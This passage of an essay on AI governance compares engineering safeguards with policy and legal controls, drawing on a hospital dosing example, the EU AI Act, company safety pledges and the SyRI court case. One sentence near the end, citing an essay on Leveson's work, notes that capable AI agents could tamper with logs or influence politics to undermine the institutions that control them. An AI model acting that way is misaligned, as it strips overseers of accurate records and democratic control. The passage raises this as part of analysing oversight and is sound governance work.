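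The replies mostly accept that human oversight often fails. Sterz and colleagues, who cite Green, specify what an overseer needs, so that a designer can tell a mere observer from someone who can reduce the risk. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Democratic institutions put checks on officials because officials are fallible, and he proposes treating overseers the same way. For the hospital, this could mean planted test cases and outside reviews of the pharmacists' decisions.

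These replies answer the claim that oversight can never work, but they don't justify a law that only requires someone to be present. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that laws such as the EU's AI Act assume a competent overseer, even though AI can erode overseers' skills, as Bainbridge described. A law could require regular measurements of overseers' hit rates, so that the hospital finds out when they are no longer competent.

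Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it applies equally to engineering measures. The Pennsylvania ethics board was certain that the block would help patients, and it changed its mind only because the researchers monitored the results every month.

### Laws that require engineering

A law can specify what designers must build as well as how people must behave, and the EU's AI Act does both. According to INNOQ's *Article 14*, Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override or reverse an output and to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, which an inspector can test. Article 14 also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Suppliers cannot build that awareness into an interface, so a hospital might try to meet this part of the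 article with a training slide.

Article 12 sets an engineering requirement that high-risk systems be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties depend more on managers, although an organisation could automate log storage.

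Most of these duties will not apply for some time. In July 2026, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and would probably cover the hospital's system. Until then, the hospital can write the same requirements into its contract with the supplier.

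Interface rules have precedents outside AI. Feng and colleagues point to laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, screens that people with disabilities can use, and controls for refusing data collection. They argue that regulators should require useful features of agents even when developers already provide them, because developers may later remove them for convenience or after a commercial test. They also want government institutes and outside evaluators to check that each feature works as intended, and to test its effect on users in case it backfires. Testing the effect on users matters because a stop button could work but go unnoticed in an emergency.

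The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, has taken a more flexible approach. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan describes risk-management guidelines that ask institutions to match their controls to the risks and scale of their AI use. A separate framework for agents in finance gives more detail on how to authorise their actions, record them and refer them to a person. Pan also warns that agents act much faster than people can change the rules that govern them. To keep its limits up to date, a bank needs software that can apply a new rule to every agent at once, and a person with the authority to change the rules.

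### Promises that companies can withdraw

A company commitment is usually quicker to make than a law and easier to abandon. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

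A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may only hand its place to a less careful rival, which is a serious argument against an unconditional pledge to pause. But making the pledge conditional meant that it was weakest when competition was strongest, which is when the public might most have wanted a pause. A law binding every developer would reduce the problem, at least among the companies it could reach.

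On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes commitments covering internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor appointed under it could be useful if the company let the auditor test safeguards directly and publish failures, but the company could later withdraw that permission.

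Public promises put some pressure on companies, because journalists and employees can see when one disappears. A promise becomes stronger when the company connects it to a mechanism. OpenAI's requirement for an approved safety case has more force now that a central service can cut off research jobs. But OpenAI controls both the requirement and the service, so outsiders still have to trust that it won't switch the service off.

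### What policy adds

People still have to decide who should control engineering measures. Someone has to choose a dose limit, say who may raise it, and pay a programmer to update it when a new drug arrives. In Uber's test vehicle, a rule requiring independent approval before anyone disabled a safety system might have kept Volvo's emergency braking on, or at least made Uber provide a replacement.

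Policy can also cover cases that nobody foresaw. A software limit acts only on the conditions its designers specified, but a rule to hold any order that looks wrong lets the pharmacist respond to something new. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health care providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It used past costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but had not recognised this source. A constraint on the model's output would hardly have helped, because the model could predict costs accurately and Black patients would still lose care.

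Policy can give the people affected by a system a way to object, even if they have no access to its controls. Dobbe describes SyRI, a Dutch government system that profiled people at risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the system and the law behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the law gave no information about which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. The ruling protected people who had no access to the system, while a better override button would have helped only the officials who used it.

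Dobbe argues that a safety constraint can be physical, organisational or legal, and that designers need to divide responsibility for enforcing each one. The weakness of legal constraints is that they are slow. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, quotes her warning that standards can take years to develop and may lag behind the technology. Leveson thinks that government must step in when companies fail to protect the public, but that it is much better for company managers to take responsibility. The essay also notes that capable AI agents could interfere with the institutions meant to control them, for example by tampering with logs or influencing politics.

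### Comparing and combining them

The two kinds of control differ on five practical points:

| | Engineering measure | Policy-only control |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on attention | Low at the moment of action, though people must design, test and maintain it | High every time the situation arises |
| Coverage | Only the cases its designers specified | Can include unforeseen cases, if someone recognises them |
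| Ease of removal | Takes a technical change, which may be quick for an administrator | A manager can withdraw a staff rule or promise with a memo, but changing a law takes a legislature |
| Outside verifiability | An inspector can attempt a forbidden action and see whether it fails | An inspector can read the rule, but needs records or observation to see whether people follow it |
| Cost | Higher at first, followed by maintenance and the handling of wrongly blocked actions | Low at first, followed by staff time at every use |

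According to the CDC, engineering controls in ordinary workplaces tend to cost more at the start and less to run. Suppose pharmacists spend one minute checking the date of the clotting result on each of 200 orders a day, or about 1,200 hours a year. A software check might take 300 hours to build and test and 50 hours a year to maintain. If it wrongly blocked ten orders a day and each took five minutes to resolve, that would add about 300 hours a year. The software would still save enough time to make up for the initial work in about four months. This comparison assumes that patients whose orders were wrongly blocked still got their drugs in time.

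The hospital can issue the rule today and build the constraint while the rule is in force. For each constraint, it should name an owner, record who may change the limit, and schedule a test in which someone attempts a forbidden order. It should also measure how long a clinician with a good reason takes to get past the block. Once the software reliably checks the date of the clotting result, pharmacists can stop checking it and spend the time on things the software can't check, such as whether the patient has been taking the tablets.
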